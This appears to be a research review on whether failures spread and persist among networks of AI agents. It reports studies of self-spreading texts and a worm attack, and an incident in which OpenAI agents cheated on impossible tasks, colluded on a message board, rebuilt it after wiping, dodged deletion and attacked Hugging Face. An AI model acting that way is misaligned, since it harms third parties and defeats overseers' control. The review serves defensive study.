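If every agent that acts on unsafe work also passes it on, these rates imply that R exceeds 1 when each compromised agent hands its work to more than about 1 to 2.5 others. Nobody tested whether agents do pass it on. Each run had a single recipient, and the researchers did not measure whether it would have affected others. They state that the experiment does not demonstrate an autonomous cascade. The experiment is also too small to show how often agents go wrong on their own, since no harm in 20 ordinary tasks is compatible with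 a true rate of up to about 14%.

### Ideas that agents pass on

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured onward spread in *Mind Viruses*. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. To produce mind viruses, they had a language model repeatedly alter candidate texts and kept the ones that spread best, so their results describe texts selected for spreading rather than ordinary mistakes.

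In their first set-up, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one was instructed to promote an idea. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea when the experiment ended. Benign ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI systems should dominate people spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

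Few agents adopted the idea when the first agent could write to only one other, which could reach the rest. In the original arrangement, much of the spread had come directly from the first agent. An operator who saw five infected agents might think they were infecting one another in a growing chain, although removing the first agent early could have prevented most of the infections.

The second set-up tested longer chains. In each round, an infected agent exchanged messages with an uninfected one, and the researchers then erased both agents' conversations, leaving only their files. Newly infected agents exchanged messages with uninfected ones in the next round, for up to ten rounds. After a small drop in the second round, the best texts spread at a nearly constant rate, even though the agent that started the chain took no part after the first round.

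How often an infected agent infected the next one depended heavily on where it had stored the text. In the runs with texts that told agents to carry out a specific action, 88% of infected agents had stored the text in a file that loads as standing instructions whenever the agent starts, and they infected the next agent in 55% of attempts. The other 12% had stored it elsewhere and succeeded in only 17% of attempts, mostly because they never mentioned it. The average success rate was about 50%, so R would exceed one if each infected agent met more than about two uninfected ones before somebody removed the text.

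But the researchers set the number of meetings, and every agent in a new round was uninfected. The experiment therefore measured only the chance of infection per meeting, which is one part of R. It could not show whether a chain would run out of agents to infect, or whether a larger population would lead to more meetings.

Some chains kept spreading after losing their original content. One text about the dominance of the United States turned into one about the importance of the agents' own operating system, but the infection rate did not drop. So R can be above one for a chain even when it is below one for the harm the chain originally carried. Texts that included an instruction to copy them word for word changed less.

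Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all infections. The warning still worked when the researchers selected new texts to overcome it. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to delete the text, so removal can spread between agents too. Orbital debris has no equivalent, because a fragment cannot bring down other fragments.

If each infected agent met six others, R would be about 3, and operators would have to warn more than two thirds of the agents to bring R below one. However, the warning in the experiment described the threat almost exactly, so it might do little against a false invoice rule that agents copy because it looks like a normal record.

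Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a local imitation of Moltbook, the social network for agents. Using the same selection method, they found no text that spread there. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the harmful ones. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at this kind of spread but no evidence that any was very successful.

### Why the same network can be safe for one message and not for another

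Agents also respond to how many of their contacts have done something. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* measured this response directly, and its 1,000-agent simulations produced sudden jumps on denser networks. The agents ran on a small open model, Mistral 7B, and were told to act as social media users who want to maximise engagement. Each agent saw one of four political posts and how many of the accounts it followed had shared it.

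An agent that followed 20 accounts became more likely than not to share a post once about six of them had. For an agent that followed 152 accounts, it took about 12 to 18. If every agent needed the same fraction of its contacts to share a post first, as in the basic version of Watts's model, the second agent would have needed about 46. Real agents with many contacts may therefore be easier to influence than that model predicts.

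How far a post spread depended on its message as well as on the network. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post about the right to own a gun, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. On the sparse network, where agents averaged two links, the gun post jumped to 73% of agents after 1.6% had shared it at the start. The reach of the other three posts grew gradually. A link density too low for one message to spread widely can therefore be high enough for another, so a single critical density for a whole deployment would be misleading.

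Most of these jumps also needed many initial sharers. On the network with five links per agent, between 6% and 21% of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the population, which means at least 59 independent sources among 1,000 agents. A fault in a model common to many agents could produce that many sources, but one agent's mistake is unlikely to. Because sharing was irreversible, the simulations cannot show whether sharing would have continued without those sources.

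### Do cascades grow with the number of agents?

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. To make this practical, they replaced live models with tables of how four models respond to the contents of their memory. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose between two words, trying to match each other, and the population usually settled on one word. They then added committed agents that always used the other word, and measured how many it took to overturn the convention.

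On the network with the most uneven links, the median share of committed agents needed to tip a population of 10,000 was 3% if they were the agents with the most links, 16% if they were chosen at random, and 35% if they were the agents with the fewest links. For most models, populations on the networks were easier to tip than one in which any agent could meet any other. A test in which all agents can talk to one another may therefore make a deployment look safer than it is.

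If these shares stayed the same in a larger population, a fixed number of committed agents would be less likely to change its convention. But Passaro and colleagues measured the thresholds only for 10,000 agents, and they never removed the committed agents after the convention changed.

The experiments without committed agents did vary the population's size, and a larger population made the favoured word more certain to win. On a network with four links per agent, agents imitating GPT-4o settled on "he" rather than "she" in 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all runs with 100,000. The network affected which word was favoured, since "she" won almost every time when all agents could meet each other.

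In Venkatesh and Cui's groups of live agents, the largest chains of delegated and revised work grew with the group, although limits on context and computing budgets cut them short. These chains were ordinary coordination, including useful work, not cascades of failures. Venkatesh and Cui also gave larger groups more work, so it is hard to tell whether the extra agents or the extra work caused the growth.

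The largest chain would be bigger in a larger group even if no chain were more likely to grow, because there would be more chains. In the study, the number of chains of size *x* fell roughly as *x*^(−α), with α between 2 and 3. If α is 2.5, 64 times as many chains should make the largest one about 64^(2/3), or 16, times as big. The limits on context and computing would reduce this figure. Venkatesh and Cui also report that chains that attract early activity go on to attract more, and that this effect is stronger in larger groups. That would be a real effect of population size, but the growth of the largest chain is weak evidence for it.

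### A belief that outlasts its cause

The closest laboratory test of a self-sustaining cascade is Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They placed 30 agents on a network and gave them an unverifiable claim, such as that tomorrow's temperature in Boston would be 45°C. The agents ran on one of two small models, Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B. Each agent was told what fraction of its neighbours accepted the claim, then decided whether to accept it too. Agents that already accepted the claim could drop it.

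The researchers then raised the share of permanent believers, agents whose position never changed, from zero to 40% and lowered it back to zero. Once the group had reached agreement, it still agreed after the share returned to zero. Implausible claims needed more pressure to take hold than plausible ones, but the agents kept them just as firmly afterwards.

The group's belief therefore depended on its history, as debris does in Gopalan and Honnappa's model of limited capacity to avoid collisions. Once most agents hold a false belief, removing its source may not eliminate it.

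It is less clear that this was a cascade. Agents that had accepted the claim heard that all their neighbours still accepted it, and they almost always kept believing it. Few agents had to be persuaded again, so the belief may have lasted because agents rarely dropped it. R measures new failures, and a lasting belief causes them only if agents act on it or persuade newcomers.

The same measurements suggest that restarting agents without the belief one at a time could fail where restarting them all together would succeed. An agent restarted alone would be surrounded by agents that still held the belief, and most agents accepted even implausible claims under enough pressure from peers. Banerjee and Moghaddas did not test this.

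The instructions also made the agents unusually easy to influence by telling them to accept a claim if enough trusted peers did. Agents with sceptical instructions never accepted it. The simulation contained no thermometer or other outside evidence, so the results might differ for facts that agents can check. All the groups had 30 members, so the simulation can't show whether there is a critical population size.

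### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The most detailed account of how the agents organised is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood Research also published. Staff at METR, which evaluates AI models, and a Redwood researcher examined more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of what agents did and reasoned.

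OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but they all got software from the same internal server and could see traces of one another's activity there. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one agent used the server to leave a message asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the resulting message board and posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

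According to OpenAI, agents had already been communicating through the server since May, and their activity caused an outage in early July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company wiped the earlier board and agents rebuilt one. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had also revoked the agents' ability to post, but that within days they found another way to leave messages.

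Agents mostly seem to have found the board themselves rather than been recruited, because they were searching the same server for the same reason. Another group had set up a separate, less important board about five hours earlier. Participation in the main board then rose as OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. A common cause and a shared channel therefore explain much of the main board's growth without recruitment.

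The way agents joined the attack, by contrast, is strong evidence that harmful behaviour spread from agent to agent. On 11 July, one agent posted a way to gain access to Hugging Face, and another confirmed that it worked. Hundreds of agents then abandoned other projects to take part. Redwood Research counted 533 agents active on the board during this period, and over 90% of them quickly joined. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

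Some agents also acted as recruiters, whose job was to persuade agents near the end of their runs to risk failing their own tasks for the group's experiments. One coordinator, a network hub that both read and wrote, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

Other agents may not join at such a high rate. At most about 6% of the agents that OpenAI launched reached the board, and many of those were already looking for ways to cheat. An agent with a solvable task might have ignored the same posts. Across the evaluation, the small number of agents that reached the board appears to have limited the attack more than any reluctance to join it.

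The number of agents could still have mattered, because each additional agent might start a board. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* separates the chance that a board starts from R. If one agent in 10,000 would start a board on its own, the chance of at least one board is about 10% with 1,000 agents and 95% with 30,000. A large evaluation can therefore be much more likely to have such an incident than a small one, even if each board would spread equally well in both.

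The attack subsided after many runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators that the investigators had identified. It had also failed to produce the scoring information the agents were seeking. METR does not know why so many runs stopped at once. They belonged to two batches that started at different times, so they had not all been running for the same length of time. Activity on the board fell sharply towards the end of 13 July.

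### Was the incident self-sustaining?

The board outlasted some attempts to stop it and did not depend on its founder alone. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent with the same task arrived, received a file of research from the founder and became the main coordinator. Some agents arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs had ended. That information could have kept a cascade going as long as new agents arrived to read it.

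However, the original causes persisted. The agents still had impossible tasks and a shared server, and OpenAI kept launching more agents. The spread was therefore not self-sustaining, and it resembles debris growth in an orbit where operators keep adding satellites. When the runs ended, activity fell even though the agents had written tens of thousands of messages.

The board's return after OpenAI wiped the first one is also ambiguous. OpenAI launched the agents behind the July attack after rebuilding the server. They could have learned from something that survived, or invented a board again because they faced similar conditions. The separate board that appeared five hours earlier makes reinvention plausible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to another common cause, one internal research model that used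 misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

The investigators did not have every message, and they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the long records. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated. These problems make exact counts uncertain, but are unlikely to change the finding that hundreds of agents took part.

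A related episode had ended about two weeks before the attack. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task was to look up information on the web under time limits, and they shared answers and ways around restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and Spencer Kitts, who analysed the posts, believe these agents were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had written about it.

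The first successful post appeared on 24 May, but activity stayed low until it jumped on 16 June. On 20 June, one agent posted a way around network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it. Records of how fast one agent can affect another are rare. Meanwhile, the wiki's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. One agent noticed and made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ so that it would survive longer. Unlike debris, which cannot move to a higher orbit to escape drag, agents can try to make what they leave behind last longer.

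Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents stopped abruptly the next day, probably because the company intervened, and returned only on 1 and 2 July. An operator may therefore be able to end such activity quickly by cutting off the agents, even when it cannot delete everything they have written. But collusion.wiki had access only to the posts, not to the agents' reasoning or OpenAI's actions, so it is unclear how many agents came because of earlier posts, or whether the posts would have drawn in new agents if OpenAI had done nothing.

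### What no study has measured

To find a critical density, researchers would have to measure R at several population sizes and check whether failures continue after the original cause is gone. No study described here has done both.

| Study | Agents | Number of agents varied? | Original cause withdrawn? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* | One recipient per run | No | No | Harm after one handover |
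| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Teams of six, and chains of pairs | No | Yes, in the chains | Chance of infection per meeting |
| *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* | 1,000 | No | No | Final number of sharers |
| Passaro and colleagues | 1,000 to 100,000 | Yes, but not for tipping points | No | Share needed to overturn a convention |
| Venkatesh and Cui | 8 to 512 | Yes | No | Size of chains of ordinary work |
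| Banerjee and Moghaddas | 30 | No | Yes | Share of agents that kept a belief |

Records of past incidents cannot easily fill this gap. In any finished chain that began with one failure, the average number of further failures per failure is just under one, because every failure except the first has one direct cause. If a single agent had set off the attack on Hugging Face, the average for its 700 participants would be 699/700, whether the attack spread in an hour or a month. Researchers have to measure R early, while most agents are still unaffected.

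*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* proposes experiments that record which agent read which text and what it then did, across different networks, starting points and defences. To test for a critical density, these experiments would also need to vary the number of agents while keeping the work per agent constant. Crawley and Tanaka propose tests that would vary the number of agents but measure how often a group succeeds rather than how failures spread.

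Researchers could plant the same error in groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, delete it after the first agents had copied it, and restart those agents. If R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, rose with group size and passed one, they would have found a critical density for that deployment. Telling an R of 0.9 from an R of 1 would take roughly 400 traced failures at each size if the number of further failures per failure varied about as much as in a simple random process. It would take more if a few highly connected agents caused most of the spread.

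## Can a failure in a software system outlast its cause?

There is little evidence of self-sustaining failures among AI agents, but engineers have long known that an ordinary computer service can stay broken after they repair the original fault. They called these breakdowns retry storms, death spirals or persistent congestion, depending on the case. In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson and colleagues (2021) named them all metastable failures and gave a common explanation.

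A service can be in one of three states. In the stable state, it recovers from any temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, it works normally, but a large enough overload can push it into the failed state, where it does very little useful work. The trigger is the event that pushes it there, such as a burst of requests or a faulty update. The service then stays in the failed state because it, or the programs using it, respond to the overload in ways that create more overload.

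### How retries keep a service overloaded

Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second, and its clients, the programs that use it, normally send 800. The service handles requests in the order they arrive. A client that gets no answer within three seconds sends its request again, up to four times. The service then stops for ten seconds.

If clients never retried, 8,000 requests would be waiting when the service came back. It can process 200 more requests a second than normally arrive, so the queue would be gone after 40 seconds.

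With retries, 800 requests a second arrive during the first three seconds of the outage, 1,600 during the next three, then 2,400, and 3,200 in the last second. When the service comes back, 17,600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait almost 18 seconds. Its client stops waiting after three seconds, but the service still processes the request. Every request therefore times out, and clients send each one five times. The load soon reaches 4,000 requests a second, even though the outage is over and clients still need only 800 answers a second.

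Retries would not sustain the overload if the service skipped requests whose clients had stopped waiting. It would then give 1,000 useful answers a second, and the backlog would shrink. The overload lasts because retries make the queue so long that clients have stopped waiting by the time the service answers them.

With these numbers, the service recovers from a two-second outage but never from a four-second one. Restarting it to empty the queue wouldn't be enough, because clients would refill it by sending another 4,000 requests a second for the next three seconds.

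Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for the load below which a service is certain to recover once the trigger is gone. When retries are the only sustaining effect, it is

stable load = normal capacity ÷ maximum number of attempts per request.

| Retries allowed | Attempts per request | Stable load with a capacity of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 |
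| 1 | 2 | 500 |
| 2 | 3 | 333 |
| 4 | 5 | 200 |
| No limit | No limit | None |

At 800 requests a second, allowing even one retry makes the service vulnerable. It may still run for years without failing, because a failure also requires a trigger that lasts long enough.

### How common are such failures?

Huang and colleagues reproduced a retry overload with MongoDB, a widely used database. Their client made about 6,200 successful requests a second. It waited three seconds for an answer before retrying, and retried each request up to four times. To trigger the overload, they briefly took away most of the main server's processing power.

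| Processing power removed | Duration | Requests per second | Did the database recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Yes |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | No |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Yes |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Yes |

In the run that failed, the client's attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful requests fell about 90%, to 600 a second. The database was still overloaded when the run ended, more than seven minutes after the trigger. A difference of one second or two percentage points separated a brief slowdown from a lasting failure, so an operator who saw a service survive one fault could easily be wrong to expect it to survive a slightly larger one.

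They also searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, though some are only plausible cases because the reports lacked detail. Retries sustained more than half of them (11 listed in the text and a twelfth in a table). Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and the longest lasted more than three days. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade were metastable. Companies mostly publish reports on severe incidents, so the survey shows that metastable failures can be serious but not how often they happen. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) consider them rare because services absorb most faults.

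A service can also get stuck without a rise in requests. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of popular answers, handles 90% of requests, so the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests a second go to the database, ten times what it can handle. Requests time out before their answers can refill the cache, so the cache stays empty. Operators accept this risk because running the service only at loads the database could handle alone would be much more expensive.

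Reducing the load doesn't always end the failure. During a test at Twitter, requests piled up in a core service and took up memory. The service then spent more time clearing memory, which slowed its work and made the queue longer. The share of successful requests was still falling even after operators had cut the load to more than 20% below its pre-peak level. Further cuts stopped the decline, but the share stayed below the service's target until operators restarted the service.

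### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a bug in an automated system deleted the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, late on 19 October 2025. Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 the next morning, and customers could use the database again within 15 minutes.

EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, didn't recover when DynamoDB did. A program that manages EC2's physical machines holds a temporary lease on each one and has to check the machine every few minutes to keep the lease. The checks relied on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage, and EC2 could not start new virtual servers on machines without a lease.

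When the database came back, the program tried to renew the leases. There were so many machines that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies. At 4:14, they began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the program's servers, which emptied their queues. The program had renewed every lease by 5:28, about three hours after engineers fixed the original fault.

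EC2 did not fully recover until 1:50 that afternoon, but not all of that delay was self-sustaining. Some of it came from a backlog of network updates that another system had to work through, which is an ordinary delay if the backlog shrinks.

Automatic health checks, a safety mechanism, also made the failure worse. They tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so the same server could fail one check and pass the next. The checks repeatedly removed working equipment from service and put it back. The extra load slowed the checking system, which then removed even more capacity. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 by switching off the automatic removal.

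The number of machines mattered in this outage only because the program could not renew that many leases in time. A faster program might have renewed them all.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Automated traders interact through prices and orders, as AI agents in a market would. The flash crash of 2010, which Hammond and colleagues cite as a warning, is therefore a test of whether a pause can stop such interactions from making a failure worse. The figures below are from a joint report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

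At 2:32 p.m., with the market already falling, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began to resell them. Their trading raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster. When other buyers became scarce, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Volume was high, but buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The price fell by 1.7% in those 14 seconds,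 and by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*, traders could place, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed no trades until it had set a new starting price by auction. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to place the orders the market needed.

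However, the fund company's program was still running. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the rest by about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly. The crash was not a metastable failure, because prices recovered before the supposed cause had gone. It is better evidence that a brief, coordinated pause can interrupt a harmful reaction even when the initial pressure continues. But it is only one case, and the timing alone doesn't show that prices would have kept falling without the pause.

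Separate pauses had the opposite effect in the market for individual stocks. Many trading firms' programs stopped automatically after large price moves. Because firms stopped or withdrew at about the same time, some stocks had almost no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. Most prices had returned to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled those trades.

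The causes of the crash remain in dispute. Euromoney's *Securities trading* quotes market participants who doubted that the fund's sale caused it. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* reports that the CFTC later alleged that Navinder Sarao, a London trader, had "directly contributed" to the crash with large sell orders he never meant to complete. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin found it "highly unlikely" that these orders caused the crash. According to *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they blame market conditions combined with one large, badly executed sale, which broadly supports the regulators. Menkveld and Yueshen's paper, also titled *The Flash Crash*, presents suggestive evidence that traders who normally keep prices in different markets aligned had stopped doing so.

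Most of this dispute is about what started the crash, but Kirilenko and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to what made it worse. They compared the day of the crash with the three previous days and found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way on all four. Behaviour that was harmless on the earlier days may therefore have contributed to the crash once buyers were scarce, much as retries are useful until a service is overloaded.

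### Load and capacity

In the simple orbital model, R rises with the number of intact objects, but for an overloaded service, the critical quantity is load relative to capacity. Eighty clients each sending ten requests a second create the same load as 8,000 each sending one every ten seconds. If the number of clients and the capacity both double, the service is no closer to failure.

A few participants can create a very large load. In 2019, the volume of data from trading in one type of futures contract at CME rose tenfold over two months. ForexLive (2019), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, attributes the surge to two firms whose algorithms had entered a loop, each competing to be the market's biggest player. CME responded with new penalties for firms that send too many messages. The 2010 crash likewise had no obvious link to the number of traders. CME Group counted more than 250 firms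 active in the E-Mini market around that time, but the supply of buy orders collapsed within minutes.

There can still be a critical number of agents if they share a service with fixed capacity. In the retry example, suppose each agent sends ten requests a second. With fewer than 20 agents, the service recovers from any temporary fault. Between 20 and 100, it works normally, but a temporary fault can cause a lasting failure. Above 100, it is overloaded even without a fault. Dividing these numbers by the service's capacity gives critical densities. Adding servers raises the critical numbers but not the densities, whereas allowing fewer retries raises the density at which the service becomes vulnerable to lasting failure.

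A vulnerable service also differs from the simple orbital model because it needs a trigger to fail, while debris above the runaway threshold grows without one. It is more like an orbit in Gopalan and Honnappa's model, where a large cloud of fragments can push the orbit into a lasting high-debris state. But a service fails within seconds, and it can recover within hours because engineers can refuse requests or delete a queue, whereas they cannot delete fragments in orbit.

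### Which of this applies to AI agents?

AI agents also share databases, search tools and models with limited capacity, and they often try again when something fails, so the arithmetic of overload applies to them whether or not they communicate. In early July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, the activity of OpenAI's agents on a shared internal server caused an outage. That event alone doesn't show that agents have caused a metastable failure, because an outage that ends as soon as the extra activity does is an ordinary overload.

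Agents may multiply requests more than ordinary clients do. If an agent attempts a task up to five times, and its software sends a request to the service up to five times in each attempt, one task can produce 25 requests. The stable load in the example then falls from 200 tasks a second to 40. An agent might also respond to an error with a long investigation that uses more of the service than the original task did. Huang and colleagues found a simpler version of this at Spotify, where extra record-keeping for timed-out requests helped sustain an overload.

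The exact thresholds depend on clients following fixed rules. If clients retry at most four times, an engineer can calculate the worst possible load, but an agent without such a limit may stop at once, wait an hour or look for another service. Isaacs and colleagues use queueing theory and simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable, but such predictions are harder if nobody knows how clients will respond to a failure.

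Flexible agents could prevent some overloads by noticing them and waiting, but most of them would have to do so. At 800 requests a second, the service in the example is sure to recover only if clients average fewer than 1.25 attempts per request. The average would exceed that limit if just over 6% of requests came from agents that made all five attempts, even if every other agent stopped after one.

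The 2010 crash also gives mixed evidence on whether better judgement would help. The fund company had made a similarly large sale within the previous year, using human traders and programs that considered price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours on that occasion, but about 20 minutes on 6 May, when the program considered only volume. A more careful rule might have avoided the sudden pressure. But in the market for individual stocks, people at many firms examined the situation and sensibly decided to trade less or not at all, and together they left some stocks with almost no buyers. AI agents that run on the same model might be especially likely to make the same cautious decision at the same moment.

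Restarting agents may also be less effective than restarting a program. Restarts helped at AWS because they emptied the queues, but agents with saved tasks could resend the same requests unless operators cleared or delayed those tasks.

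## Can retiring, throttling and coordinating agents stop a cascade?

Operators have more control over agents than over debris, and each kind of control reduces a different part of R. Retiring failed agents and deleting their residue shortens the time in which a failure can cause others. Throttling agents, for example by limiting how many others they can message, cuts the number of contacts. Coordinating them through shared warnings or checks on one another's work lowers the chance that a contact does harm.

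### How much control is enough?

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running agents, in an isolated network, with 450 trials on each of five models. The attack took hold and made the agent try to infect others in 40% of trials with the most resistant model, Kimi-K2.5, and in 84% with the least resistant, Minimax-M2.5.

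They used these rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations. In each cycle, every infected agent meets five others, and operators clear a fixed share of the infected agents, which can then catch the infection again. The formula is

R = ln(1 + contacts × success rate) ÷ −ln(1 − share cleared).

With five contacts and 5% cleared per cycle, R is between 21 and 32, and the infection settles at 95% to 97% of all agents. The logarithms convert chances per cycle into continuous rates. Counting the further infections that each infection causes would give an R of about 38 to 80, but both measures pass one at the same point, when

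contacts × success rate = share cleared ÷ share not cleared.

The table applies the formula to stronger controls. Only the first row's values of R are from Zhang and colleagues.

| Contacts per cycle | Infected agents cleared per cycle | R, most resistant model | R, least resistant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 21 | 32 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 5% | 6.6 | 12 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.9 |

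Neither control is enough alone at these levels, but together they stop the outbreak. If operators clear half the infected agents per cycle and leave contacts at five, between 37% and 58% of agents stay infected. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that frequent cleanup cannot prevent widespread infection by itself. Their formula doesn't support such a general claim, because clearing more than 67% per cycle would stop the outbreak with the most resistant model, and clearing more than 81% would stop it with the least resistant. Whether operators could clear agents that quickly depends on how long a cycle lasts.

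Slowing the agents down helps for the same reason. If agents interact a tenth as often while operators keep clearing at the same hourly rate, R falls to a tenth of its value, or about 2 to 3. Slowing them 33-fold would stop the outbreak with every model, but it would presumably delay the agents' useful work just as much.

Stopping a cascade only by lowering the success rate would require agents to resist almost every attempt. With five contacts and 5% of infected agents cleared per cycle, the rate would have to fall to about 1%. If operators cleared half the infected agents per cycle, a rate of 20% would be low enough. The strongest written safety rules that Zhang and colleagues found in public use cut the average rate across four models from 65% to 37%. The more specific warning against "mind viruses" worked much better.

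Agents can also check one another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* cites research in which teams coped better with faulty members when agents could challenge each other's outputs or an inspector reviewed their messages. But a channel that agents use to warn each other can also carry failures. Operators can avoid this by posting warnings in a channel that agents can read but not write to.

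This projection assumes frequency-dependent contact, meaning that the number of contacts per agent doesn't depend on fleet size, so R would be the same with 400 agents as with 40,000. A critical density exists only if fleet size changes the number of contacts per agent, the success rate or the share that operators can clear.

### What does the projection leave out?

The projection assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. If some agents that both read and write were highly connected, an outbreak would be harder to stop by clearing agents at random, but those agents would be the obvious ones for operators to clear first.

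It also assumes a fixed success rate. In chains of up to five agents, the rate per step ranged from 74% to 96%, depending on the infection's route, and was lowest where agents reworded the text as they passed it on. The overall rates of 40% to 84% include up to three attempts per agent. On the first attempt alone they were 22% to 62%, so limiting repeated attempts would lower the success rate as well as the number of contacts. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in real deployments, where ordinary messages dilute harmful ones and people may notice something odd.

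The assumption that a treated agent is clean is more worrying, because restarting an agent may not clear the infection. In all 90 persistence tests, the infection survived five restarts. Suppose operators treat half the infected agents per cycle, but a fifth of those catch the infection again from their own files, so only 40% are really cleared. With one contact per cycle, R for the least resistant model then rises from 0.9 to 1.2, and a control that seemed sufficient fails.

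Operators need to measure spread as well as damage, because a control can stop the damage without stopping the spread. In tests of two of OpenClaw's built-in controls, blocking unapproved commands stopped the harmful actions, but agents still caught the infection and passed it on at nearly the original rate. Isolating an agent's tools, so that changes to the agent's set-up don't outlast the session, stopped the infection completely.

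### Can operators act fast enough?

Clearing a fixed percentage of infected agents per cycle also requires a cleanup team that grows with the outbreak. If the team can clear at most 100 agents per cycle, it cannot contain an outbreak above a critical size. With one contact and a 40% success rate, that size is 250 infected agents, and an outbreak that starts with one agent passes it after about 16 cycles if nobody notices. With five contacts and an 84% success rate, the critical size is only 23, and the outbreak passes it in two cycles.

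The size of the fleet then matters. If 1% of agents are infected, a fleet of 10,000 has 100 infected agents and a fleet of 40,000 has 400. In the slower example, the team can contain only the smaller outbreak. So a company that adds agents without adding capacity to clear infected ones could cross a critical density, even if each agent still meets only one other. The same applies to an orbit where satellites have a limited capacity for avoidance manoeuvres.

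Automatic controls could act much faster than a team, as the five-second trading pause in 2010 did. But a check that wrongly flags 1% of healthy agents would stop about 400 out of 40,000 each cycle, and their work might then overload the rest.

### What if agents copy themselves to other machines?

An operator can retire only the agents it can reach. If an agent breaks into someone else's computer and installs a copy of its model there, the operator may not know the copy exists.

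RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, measured skills a model would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power and copying its weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 kinds of task. RepliBench tested the skills separately, so it did not show that a model could carry out the whole process.

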